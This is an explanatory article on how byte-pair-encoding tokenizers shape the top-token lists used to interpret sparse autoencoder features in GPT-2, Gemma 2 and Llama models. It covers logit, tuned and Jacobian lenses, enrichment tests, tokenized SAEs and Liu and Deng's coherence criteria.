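# How the tokenizer affects readings of what a language-model feature promotes

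## Tokens, morphemes and how a feature's output effect is read

A large language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which may have from fifty thousand to over a quarter of a million entries. Some tokens are whole words, but many are parts of words or a few of the bytes that make up one written character. Researchers look inside the model for units of meaning, called features, and often describe a feature by listing the tokens whose scores it raises. If the list is "hair", "Hair", "hairs", they conclude that the feature makes the model write about hair. This method takes little effort and often works, but it depends on a vocabulary that a compression algorithm built by counting letters, so part of the list may reflect those counts more than the feature.

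### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

The algorithm is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage described in 1994 as a way to compress files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation systems, whose fixed word lists could not cover every German compound or Russian word ending. BPE starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats this for a chosen number of merges, which is the only setting.

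Their sample code runs on a corpus of four words, each with an end marker: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Initially the pairs e+s, s+t and t+marker all occur nine times, and the code breaks the tie by taking the first. The first three merges therefore produce "es", "est" and "est" with the end marker. The next two produce "lo" and "low", which occur seven times each. Then come "ne", "new" and "newest" (six times each), "low" with its end marker (five) and "wi" (three). After these ten merges, "newest" is one token, "lower" is low|e|r, and "widest" is wi|d|est.

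The vocabulary keeps every intermediate token, so "Es" and "ne" remain in it although no word in the corpus is split into them any more. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) traces odd entries in real vocabularies to the same cause. One example is the GPT-2 token "TheNitrome", left over from the merges that built the username "TheNitromeFan".

Most current models run BPE on bytes instead of characters. A vocabulary covering all of Unicode would need over 130,000 entries before the first merge, whereas bytes need 256, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2. The usual encoding, UTF-8, writes each character as one to four bytes, which Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) explain with Korean and emoji in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*. An English letter takes one byte, while the Korean syllable 권 takes three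 (EA B6 8C in hexadecimal). BPE has no rule that keeps these three bytes together, so the pair B6 8C becomes a token of its own if it is frequent enough.

Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each of many millions of features, lists this two-byte token among those that one feature of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B pushes down most. It prints the token as "¶Į", using one stand-in symbol per byte. The same two bytes also end 嶌, a character found in Japanese surnames, so the token does not belong to one script. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) distinguishes byte-level tokenizers, such as Llama 3's, from "byte-fallback" ones, in which every token must be valid text except for the single bytes held in reserve. A byte-level tokenizer can split characters in any script that goes beyond the 128 basic ASCII characters.

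A word can also have different tokens depending on whether a space comes before it. Radford and colleagues found that BPE gave separate entries to "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they barred merges between letters and punctuation. They made an exception for spaces because this compressed the text much better. A space therefore joins the word after it, and "␣dog" (where ␣ stands for the space) is a different token from "dog". In the middle of a sentence the token is "␣dog", while at the start of a line or after a bracket it is "dog". Capitalization adds more variants. On one Neuronpedia page, for a feature labelled "documentation links and related topics", the top ten tokens are "Introduction", "Concepts", "␣Introduction", "Installation", "概念", "introduction", "␣concepts", "␣Concepts", "Using" and "concepts". These are variants of four words, if the Chinese token is counted under its English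 translation, "concept".

### Morphemes

Linguists instead divide words into morphemes, the smallest units of a language that carry meaning or grammatical function. "Widest" has two morphemes: the stem "wide", which carries the main meaning, and the affix "-est", which attaches to a stem and cannot stand alone. Affixes are used in inflection, which produces another form of the same word ("wider" and "widest" from "wide", "cats" from "cat"), and in derivation, which produces a new word, often of another part of speech ("widen" and "width" from "wide", "unhappy" from "happy").

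The morphemes of "widest" are wide + -est, but BPE splits it into wi|d|est, which isolates the suffix and breaks the stem. The algorithm formed "est" because two words in the corpus share it, while "wid" was too rare to merge before the algorithm stopped. Two more merges would make "widest" a single token with no boundary between stem and suffix, as has already happened with "newest". No split of the six letters can keep both morphemes whole, because "wide" and "-est" share an e.

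### From a feature to a list of tokens

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, keeps a vector called the residual stream at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the model then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

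A feature is a direction in this vector space. Single coordinates seldom have a single meaning, because, as Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, put it, a model represents more features than it has directions to put them in. The usual tool for pulling them apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from $z$:

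$$z_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot x + a_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $e_i$ and $d_i$ are that feature's vectors, and $a_i$ and $c$ are learned offsets. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. In the version Anthropic's researchers describe on the Transformer Circuits Thread, training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity in $z$, so that a few active features from a large pool account for each activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper applying this to language models, reported features that were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods.

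Each feature $i$ thus has two parts. Its encoder direction, $e_i$, determines which activations switch it on. Its decoder direction, $d_i$, is the vector that it adds to the residual stream once it is on. To see which tokens that vector favours, one can skip all the remaining layers and apply the unembedding at once:

$$\text{direct effect of feature } i = W_U\,\text{norm}(d_i)$$

This gives one number per token, the dot product of the token's row with the rescaled decoder direction. The top-token list shows the ten or twenty tokens with the highest numbers. The calculation doesn't require running the model on any text.

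The formula gives only a feature's direct effect on the output. A feature in the eighth layer also changes what the ninth and later layers compute, and its total effect includes those changes. For this reason, Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin, whose 2024 post *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* did much to spread the method, warned readers against over-interpreting the direct effect. They left open how much the direct and total effects can differ.

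### Lenses

The title of that post refers to an older technique, the logit lens. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's final unembedding to the residual stream at intermediate layers, as though the model had stopped there. The readings often made sense, progressing over the layers from nonsense to rough guesses to the eventual prediction. Nostalgebraist's explanation is that each layer only adds a change to the vector it receives, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next.

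In one of its examples, the input ends with "GPT-3, an aut". The top token is "oreceptor" in intermediate layers and then "oregressive" in later ones, which completes "autoregressive". Both tokens make sense only when read after "aut".

The logit lens works less well on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens also systematically favoured certain vocabulary items. Its token probabilities, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. The paper's tuned lens sharply reduced this bias. It adjusts the hidden state $h$ with a correction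 fitted separately for each layer, $A_\ell h + b_\ell$, before applying the logit lens. Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, obtains its correction from the model's own derivatives. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities: here, how far each coordinate of the final residual stream moves when one coordinate at layer $\ell$ moves slightly. The method averages this table over a thousand prompts, over every starting position $t$, and over that position and all later ones $t'$:

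$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}\left(\frac{\partial f_{t'}}{\partial h_t}\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $f_{t'}$ is the residual stream after the last layer at position $t'$. To read a hidden state $h$ from layer $\ell$, one computes

$$\text{token scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)$$

The average Jacobian maps the hidden state to the final layer, where the ordinary unembedding converts it to logits. Averaging over many contexts is meant to isolate what an activation generally disposes the model to say, apart from its effect in one particular prompt. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) uses similar terms to contrast this derivative-based method with the tuned lens, a decoder trained by supervision. The same matrix gives a rough estimate of a feature's total effect, $W_U J_\ell d_i$, which includes the average response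 of the later layers that the direct effect ignores.

The average Jacobian is still a linear approximation. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that if activations were Gaussian, it would be exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of the final-layer states. Real activations are not Gaussian, and the later layers are not linear. In Qwen3-8B, the model they measured, the errors from both grow with distance to the output. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' difficulty interpreting the readings in roughly the first third of the layers.

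All the lenses end by multiplying by $W_U$ and ranking vocabulary entries, and this shared step matters more for the tokenizer question than the differences between them. A better lens corrects the coordinates but cannot rank anything that has no row in $W_U$, so the Jacobian lens, in its basic form, finds only concepts that fit in a single token.

### One direction, two vocabularies

An invented example shows which part of a list comes from the vocabulary. The residual stream has only two coordinates, we ignore the rescaling, and a feature has the decoder direction $d = (2, 1)$. The model is about to write one of five words. Each word is a single token in vocabulary 1, but vocabulary 2 splits every word except "vast" into two tokens. The table gives each token's row in the unembedding matrix and, after the arrow, that row's dot product with $d$.

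| Word | Vocabulary 1 | Vocabulary 2, first token | Vocabulary 2, second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| wide | ␣wide (2, 2) → 6 | ␣wi (0.5, 1) → 2 | de (1.5, 1) → 4 |
| wife | ␣wife (−1, 0) → −2 | ␣wi (0.5, 1) → 2 | fe (−1.5, −1) → −4 |
| broad | ␣broad (2, 1) → 5 | ␣br (0, 0) → 0 | oad (2, 1) → 5 |
| brown | ␣brown (−2, −1) → −5 | ␣br (0, 0) → 0 | own (−2, −1) → −5 |
| vast | ␣vast (1, 1) → 3 | ␣vast (1, 1) → 3 | |

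The rows of vocabulary 2 follow from those of vocabulary 1 if we assume that "wide" and "wife" are equally likely before the feature acts, and that "broad" and "brown" are too. The fragment "␣wi" begins both "wide" and "wife", so its row is the average of theirs, and the second fragment's row is the difference between the whole word's row and that average. The scores of a word's fragments then add up to its score in vocabulary 1, so for "wide", 2 + 4 = 6. If the feature is active at both positions, a small push along $d$ has the same effect on the text in either vocabulary, because it changes the probabilities of the five words by the same amounts.

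The lists still differ. Vocabulary 1 gives "␣wide" (6), "␣broad" (5) and "␣vast" (3), and a reader would label the feature "large extent" or something similar. Vocabulary 2 gives "oad" (5), "de" (4), "␣vast" (3) and "␣wi" (2). Because "oad" might be the end of "road" or "toad", and "de" is a common word in French and Spanish, a careful reader would probably write down "vast" and treat the rest as noise. The order also changes, with the fragment of "broad" coming first even though the feature favours "wide" over "broad".

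From here on, a confound is a property of a top-token list that comes from the vocabulary and not from what the feature does to text. The disappearance of "wide" and the high rank of "oad" are both confounds. Spelling variants cause the opposite kind. If vocabulary 1 also contained "wide" and "␣Wide", with rows close to that of "␣wide", the top three entries would all be the same word. This would push "broad" and "vast" off the list and make the feature look narrower than it is.

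Some misleading token lists have causes other than the tokenizer. Later layers may cancel a feature's direct effect, or the logit lens may decode an early layer in the wrong coordinates. Both problems would also occur with a vocabulary of whole words. A clean test of the tokenizer's role would hold the feature's effect on text fixed and change the vocabulary, as the table does. This isn't quite possible with a real model, because a model trained with a different tokenizer also learns different features, so most of the evidence is less direct.

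### Who reads the lists

People read a feature's output effect on feature dashboards. Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and other vectors, and its pages show the passages that most strongly activate a feature, alongside the tokens with the highest logits.

Language models also interpret a feature's top logits, the tokens it promotes most. In automatic labelling, an "explainer" model receives data about a feature and writes a short description of it. One of the labellers on Neuronpedia is given the ten top logits along with the tokens that activate the feature. For one feature of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the explainer had to find a common pattern in six pieces of Arabic, the Chinese word 不 ("not"), a Telugu suffix, and the Latin-script strings "is" and "tais".

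Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured how well such labels work. They gave GPT-4o mini the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens of each feature and asked for a description. A judge model then had to match the description to one of three sets of generated text, only one of which was written with that feature amplified. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2, descriptions from token lists succeeded in 56.5% of cases, against 49.2% for descriptions from the text that activates the feature. Prompts built from the tokens and descriptions also activated 62% of the "dead" features in the residual stream, which no known text had activated. So the lists hold real information, even if the vocabulary distorts them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues name the vocabulary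 as a limit, since the method can describe only what tokens can express.

The third use is choosing features for steering, which means amplifying a feature to push the model's writing towards a topic. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) take a feature's 20 top tokens, amplify the feature while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience,", and record how much probability the highest-ranked of the 20 gains, weighted by its rank. They call this the output score. A feature with the list "␣hair", "␣Hair", "␣hairs", "hair", "Hair" scored 0.81, and steering with it made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess. Another feature had five spellings of "primary" at the top of its list but scored almost zero. When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the preceding word were "primary". This list is misleading because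 the feature detects "primary" in the input and does little to produce it, not because of the tokenizer.

Discarding features with low output scores improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, SAE steering at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.293 without a filter and 0.546 with the strictest one. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also found that using the output score improved steering in three models (from 0.133 to 0.233 in one of them), and that its own selection method produced larger gains.

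The output score is based on 20 tokens from the vocabulary. In their experiments before AxBench, Arad and colleagues also measured success by counting how often any of those 20 tokens appeared in the steered text. With a list like the one from vocabulary 2, every "de" in the output would count as a hit.

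## GPT-2 small: features that promote spaces, capitals and word endings

A list of ten or twenty tokens covers very little of GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin looked at a feature's logits across the whole vocabulary. They used SAEs they had trained on GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model from 2019, and picked layer 8 "for no particular reason". The post is informal and the model is old, but it is still a good place to start because several of the features promote things that a top-ten list can hardly show, such as the absence of a space.

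### The shape of the whole distribution

For most features, a histogram of the logits looks like a bell curve with a few outliers on the right, which are often related words. The outliers for feature 6649, for example, include statistics terms. The tokens with the lowest logits seldom make sense. A list of top tokens suits such a feature because it shows the outliers. Other features have histograms with two humps or a thick tail on one side.

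Bloom and Lin sorted the histograms with three statistics. Let $\ell_t$ be the feature's logit for token $t$, and let $\mu$ be the mean over the vocabulary:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\operatorname{avg}(\ell_t-\mu)^2}, \qquad \text{skewness} = \frac{\operatorname{avg}(\ell_t-\mu)^3}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{\operatorname{avg}(\ell_t-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4}$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures the spread. Skewness is positive if the longer tail is on the right and negative if it is on the left. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

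The idea came from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which studied single neurons. Its examples included a "prediction" neuron that raised the logits of years (integers from 1700 to 2050), a "suppression" neuron that lowered the logits of tokens containing an opening parenthesis, and a "partition" neuron that raised the logits of tokens beginning with a space and lowered the rest.

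An idealized case shows why these statistics can be used to distinguish such features. Suppose a feature raises the logits of a share $p$ of the vocabulary by one and leaves the rest unchanged. The logit changes then have standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, skewness $(1-2p)/\sigma$ and kurtosis $1/\sigma^2 - 3$. The table applies these formulas to sets of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

| Tokens raised | Size of set | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
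|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a leading space | 17,122 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| With a leading space | 33,135 | 0.47 | −0.67 | 1.5 |
| All digits | 1,691 | 0.18 | 5.2 | 28 |
| Any ten tokens | 10 | 0.014 | 71 | about 5,000 |

The pattern matches the classes that Bloom and Lin describe, although noise in real features pulls the values towards those of a normal distribution. Their partition features have a high standard deviation, positive skewness and low kurtosis, as in the first row. The two humps correspond to combinations of leading space and capital letter. Prediction features have high skewness and a moderate standard deviation, and promote sets such as digits, words in capitals or one form of the verb. "Local context" features have very high kurtosis and promote a few tokens, such as those that close an open bracket or quotation mark.

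Suppression features have negative skewness and low kurtosis, as in the second row. Raising two thirds of the vocabulary amounts to lowering the other third, so Bloom and Lin understandably doubted that a clear boundary separates suppression features from partition features. The suppression neurons described by Gurnee and colleagues have high kurtosis, so "suppression" refers to two rather different shapes of distribution.

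Bloom and Lin gave no exact thresholds and did not count the features in each class. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) needed thresholds, and shows how arbitrary they can be. It fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000, then chose a kurtosis cutoff for prediction and suppression neurons that kept the classes from overlapping. That cutoff was 231 above the kurtosis of a normal distribution, while the idealized digit feature in the table is only 25 above the kurtosis of a normal distribution.

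The classes also depend on the tokenizer. GPT-2 has 1,691 all-digit tokens because BPE merged digits into strings such as "111". A tokenizer that splits every number into single digits has only ten such tokens, and there the same tendency to write a number would look like a local context feature. Kurtosis carries some information about meaning. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) found that the median Llama-2-7B neuron among those earlier work had tied to single concepts had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. But their search for high-kurtosis directions kept converging on "glitch tokens", barely trained vocabulary entries with extreme values, so they had to mask them.

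### Testing a class of tokens

A histogram with two humps shows that a feature separates two groups of tokens, but not what the groups are. To identify them, Bloom and Lin adapted a test from biology. Biologists rank thousands of genes by activity and check whether a known set, such as the genes for insulin signalling, is concentrated near the top or the bottom. Token set enrichment analysis does the same with a set of tokens, ranking the vocabulary by a feature's logits. Going down the ranking, a running sum increases at each token in the set and decreases at each token outside it. In the usual version of the test, the steps are scaled so that the sum ends at zero, and the score is the sum's largest distance from zero.

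In the invented vocabulary 1, the ranking was "wide", "broad", "vast", "wife", "brown". For the set of words for large extent ("wide", "broad" and "vast"), each member adds 1/3 and each other word subtracts 1/2, so the running sum is 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1/2, 0 and the score is 1. For the set of words beginning with "wi", the running sum is 1/2, 1/6, −1/6, 1/3, 0 and the score is 1/2, so the first description fits the ranking better by this test.

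Someone has to think of the set of tokens beforehand, which Bloom and Lin call the method's key limitation. They tried spelling patterns, parts of speech assigned by the language-processing toolkit NLTK, and the 300 most common American names for boys and for girls. To save effort, they scored only the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, which leaves out the suppression features. They computed no p-values and set no significance threshold. Some sets also generally scored higher than others, so a high score was mainly a reason to inspect the feature.

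### Six features from layer 8

The dashboard for **feature 4467** gives little hint of its function. Bloom and Lin coloured the histogram by whether each token starts with a space, which showed that the feature promotes tokens that don't. There are some 17,000 such tokens, so anything else the top ten share may be accidental. In ordinary text, the feature corresponds to places where the next thing is not a space followed by a new word. Expressing this in GPT-2's vocabulary involves promoting thousands of tokens, but if the tokenizer kept the space as a separate token, much the same feature might simply suppress that one.

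The top tokens of **feature 89** are pairs of capital letters with a space in front, so a reader would label it as promoting those pairs. But the enrichment test gave it a high score for the set of 2,775 tokens written in capitals, and the histogram showed that it raises many of them. The feature also improves the model's predictions before text in capitals that doesn't fit the two-letter pattern. The top-token list was accurate for the tokens it included, but it made the feature look much narrower than it is.

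**Feature 5382** had the highest score of all for verbs ending in "-ing", such as "␣having" and "␣including". NLTK's tagger is meant for words in sentences and makes mistakes on isolated tokens, so it had labeled "␣Viking", "Ring" and "String" as verbs. The feature does not promote these three, which sit far to the left of the real verbs in the histogram. A feature for the letters i-n-g would have promoted "String" as well, so Feature 5382 seems to promote tokens with the grammatical suffix (a morpheme), even though "␣having" is a single token with no boundary before "-ing".

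For **feature 18006**, the test identified two sets of tokens, past participles and past-tense verbs. Most English verbs use one form for both ("pledged", "remained"), so the tagger must assign isolated tokens to a set with little basis for choosing. Bloom and Lin suggest comparing verbs whose forms differ, such as "began" and "begun" or "saw" and "seen", but did not do so. Comparing irregular verbs would also show whether the feature promotes verbs by tense or only by the spelling "-ed".

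**Feature 2896** scored high for boys' names and low for girls' names, but it is not a name feature. Boys' names were the closest match among the sets tested. The tokens the feature raises include titles such as "Mr", its ten lowest logits are mostly terms related to women, and it often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his".

**Feature 18206** promotes girls' names, including "␣Nicole" and "␣Louise", which were not in the set of 300. It often fires on female names, most strongly on the second token of split names. The tokenizer splits "Carole" into "␣Car" and "ole", and the feature fires on that "ole" but not on "ole" by itself. The model has evidently combined the two fragments by layer 8, a process called detokenization. The top-token list is right in this case, even though the feature fires on a meaningless fragment.

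### Has the model just read the name, or is it about to write one?

Feature 18206 also fires on the single token "␣Carol", and Bloom and Lin could not say exactly what it does there. Its role is hard to determine because GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and final vectors into logits. A direction that records "the current token is Carol" will therefore give "Carol" a high logit when multiplied by $W_U$. The list of promoted tokens looks like a prediction even if the feature only keeps track of the input.

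Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, measured how often this happens in the same family of SAEs. For 89% of the features that fire on essentially one word, the top promoted token was that word, compared with 12% for other features. Removing such features lowered the word's logit in 178 of 208 tests on layers of newer models. But these tests measure the logit right after the word has occurred, and words rarely appear twice in a row, so a real effect on the logit may change little in the text.

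Nearly all of these GPT-2 features are in the first layer, so the 89% figure is weaker evidence about layer 8. GPT-2's tied embeddings don't explain the feature classes. Gurnee and colleagues repeated their neuron analysis on five Pythia models to check for an effect of tying, and found largely the same patterns. Bloom and Lin's warning about the direct effect is a more serious concern, because four layers of GPT-2 small come after the point where they read the features.

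### Digits in base64

A one-layer model avoids most of that last problem. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the feed-forward part of a one-layer transformer. No later layer can alter what a feature there adds, so its direct effect is its total effect, apart from the final rescaling. The team also checked the lists by setting features to zero and seeing which predictions got worse.

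Several of their features concern base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits, "+" and "/". It is common in web addresses and source code, and looks like random characters. An SAE with 512 features had one for base64, which fired on all base64 tokens. In an SAE with 4,096 features, three features replaced it, and all three promoted plausible pieces of base64 such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp". At first this looked like a bug, because it was unclear why a model would need three features for random strings.

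One of the three features fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. They promote nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives much lower logits to digits. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer. If an 8 is followed by a 9, BPE merges them into the single token "89", so "Bq89mp" reaches the model as Bq|89|mp, not Bq|8|9|mp. When the current token is a lone digit, the next token therefore can't be a digit, even if the characters are random. The model has learned this rule, and an SAE with enough features separates it out.

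The third feature is unrelated to merges. One clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its top examples contained stretches that decode into readable text, while none of the top examples for the other two features did.

For the letter and digit features, a list of fragments is the correct description. Base64 has no words, so "Gp" isn't the remnant of a word that a better tokenizer would have kept whole. The low logits for digits are also correct, although they exist only because of BPE. Without its merges, the model would have no reason to predict a non-digit after a digit. In the invented vocabulary 2, by contrast, the feature promotes "broad", but the list shows "oad". The two kinds of list look alike on a dashboard, so distinguishing them requires checking what the feature does to text, as Bricken and colleagues did with their ablations.

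An Arabic feature in the same model gives a similar result. Its top tokens include the bytes D8 and D9, which often begin an Arabic letter in UTF-8, and removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a matching feature. The two features fired on the same text (correlation 0.91), but their logits over the whole vocabulary correlated at only 0.23. They agreed on the Arabic tokens and differed on the rest, which Bricken and colleagues attribute to interference between features that share the same space. Most of a histogram may therefore be such noise, which is a reason to be cautious about statistics that include every token.

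### Features that stand for one token

In small SAEs, Bricken and colleagues also found many features that fire on every instance of a single token, such as the "␣P" that begins "␣Pattern". In larger SAEs, the "␣P" feature split into many features for different contexts. They found single-token features even after randomly shuffling the model's weights, which left it unable to compute anything useful. Some of these features must therefore come from the text and the SAE's training, and need not reflect anything the model has learned.

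In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs, the source of the six features above. They estimated that 35 to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. In layer 8, 76% of features responded to at least one token presented without context. They labelled 13 of the first 21 features in that layer as standing for one token or a collection of tokens, including "told", "recipe", "L" and the fragment "Ste".

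Their explanation has two parts. Even in deep layers, the activation at a position stays similar to the activation its token would produce alone. Some short sequences also occur over a million times more often in the training text than others, so an SAE lowers its error most by memorizing them.

The number of single-token features depends heavily on the definition. Cho and colleagues require one token to dominate a feature's strongest activations, the second-strongest activation to be at least 30% below the strongest, and the token to start with a space. Only 364 features across all twelve layers of GPT-2 small pass, including one in layer 8. Without the space rule, which is meant to exclude fragments, 4,227 pass. A feature that fires equally hard on every "told" would fail the 30% rule, so that rule may account for much of the gap between the two studies. Newer models also have token-bound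 features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the top-ranked candidates for reasoning features in Gemma 3 and other models, and found that between 30% and 78% of them, depending on the model, layer and data, relied heavily on a few tokens.

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to give the SAE the identity of the current token for free. They add a lookup table with one learned vector $b_t$ for each vocabulary entry $t$, and leave the encoder unchanged:

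$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b_t$$

Each $b_t$ starts from the activation that the token produces without context. Since the table already supplies that part, the features can specialize in what the context adds. In the resulting SAEs, fewer than 5% of features responded to any single token. These SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active features, and reached it six to ten times faster in training. In a small blind rating of 20 features per SAE, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale for one SAE type and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another.

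The ratings are too few to prove much. A longer blog post, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, reports a drawback of the table: 10 to 50% of the features in the new SAEs never fire. In the comments, a reader asked whether the improvement came just from having 50,000 extra vectors. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that a small SAE with the table beat an ordinary one eight times its size, though the large one had trained only briefly. They agreed that a fuller comparison would be fair.

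In a tokenized SAE, the lookup table takes over much of the representation of spelling variants from the features, which matters when reading top-token lists. "␣The" and "The" each have their own vector in the table, and such pairs are nearly parallel. The table doesn't remove fragments altogether. Among the first 25 features of one tokenized SAE, two fire on the second token of a word and one fires on single letters inside Polish words. These features depend on a token's position within a word, which the table doesn't encode.

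Features about token form may belong to one particular SAE rather than to the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Features that changed between seeds were more often described in terms of substrings, capitalization or punctuation, while stable features more often covered phrases, syntactic roles and broader groups of meaning. A list of fragments may therefore describe a feature correctly even if the next training run may not find that feature.

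## Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1: when a list of top tokens counts as meaningful

Bloom and Lin examined their six GPT-2 features one at a time. That isn't practical for Google's Gemma 2 9B, where the SAE at each layer has 16,384 features, so Liu and Deng wrote a rule for deciding whether a top-token list is coherent. The rule uses only the weights of the model and the SAE. They applied it to every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The rule is three formulas, so we can work out whether it favours shared meaning or shared spelling.

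### Three criteria for a coherent list

The criterion closest to the tokenizer question is edit distance. The Levenshtein distance between two strings, $\text{lev}(s,t)$, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Liu and Deng convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\text{similarity}(s,t) = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(s,t)}{\max(|s|,|t|)}$$

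Here $|s|$ is the number of characters in $s$. They average this over all 45 pairs of the top ten tokens. They reason that the top tokens of a semantic feature should mostly be variants of one word, such as "http", "HTTP" and "https".

The same 45 pairs must also have a high average cosine similarity between their embeddings, the vectors the model has learned for the tokens. Liu and Deng include this requirement to capture which tokens the model represents as related, regardless of spelling.

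The last criterion is low entropy. The 100 highest logits become probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_{100}$ through the usual softmax, and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{100} p_t \ln p_t$$

It is 0 if one token has all the probability and $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ if all 100 share it equally. A low value means the feature strongly favours very few tokens.

Liu and Deng chose these three measures from 23 candidates because they correlate only moderately with one another. None of the three has a natural gap between good and bad lists, so Liu and Deng used each measure's median at one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, as the cutoff everywhere. A feature is "semantic" if it passes all three cutoffs.

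| Model | Edit similarity, at least | Cosine similarity, at least | Entropy, at most | Features passing, average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.61 | 24.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.55 | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.91 | 20.8% |

The share of features that pass depends heavily on the cutoffs, so it doesn't show that a quarter of Gemma's features have a meaning and the rest don't. At the layer that supplies the cutoffs, half the features pass each criterion by construction. An eighth would pass all three if the criteria were independent, and half would if they always agreed. When the cutoffs are set at the 25th percentile, 50.5% of Gemma 2 9B's features pass, compared with 10.0% at the 75th.

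The pattern across layers, however, hardly changes between those two settings. In both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, it starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer.

Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the embeddings. Gemma 2, like GPT-2, uses the same (tied) embedding matrix for input and output, while Llama 3.1 8B has separate ones. When the researchers compared each feature's encoder direction with Llama's input embeddings, the pattern reversed, with many features passing in the early layers and almost none after the first third. Llama's early features thus have coherent lists of tokens they recognize, but not of tokens they promote. Because Gemma's embeddings are tied, a feature's top tokens could be ones it records or ones it promotes, the same ambiguity Bloom and Lin encountered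 with "␣Carol". The high pass rate in Gemma's first layers is therefore weak evidence about what those features make the model write.

### What the judge and the ablations confirm

To check the rule, Liu and Deng gave Llama 3 70B lists of top tokens and asked whether the tokens in each list had one coherent meaning. At each of eight layers per model, they tested 1,000 features that passed all three criteria and 1,000 that failed all three. Llama 3 70B's answers matched the rule about nine times out of ten (an average Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.83). But they didn't test features that passed only one or two criteria, where agreement would be hardest.

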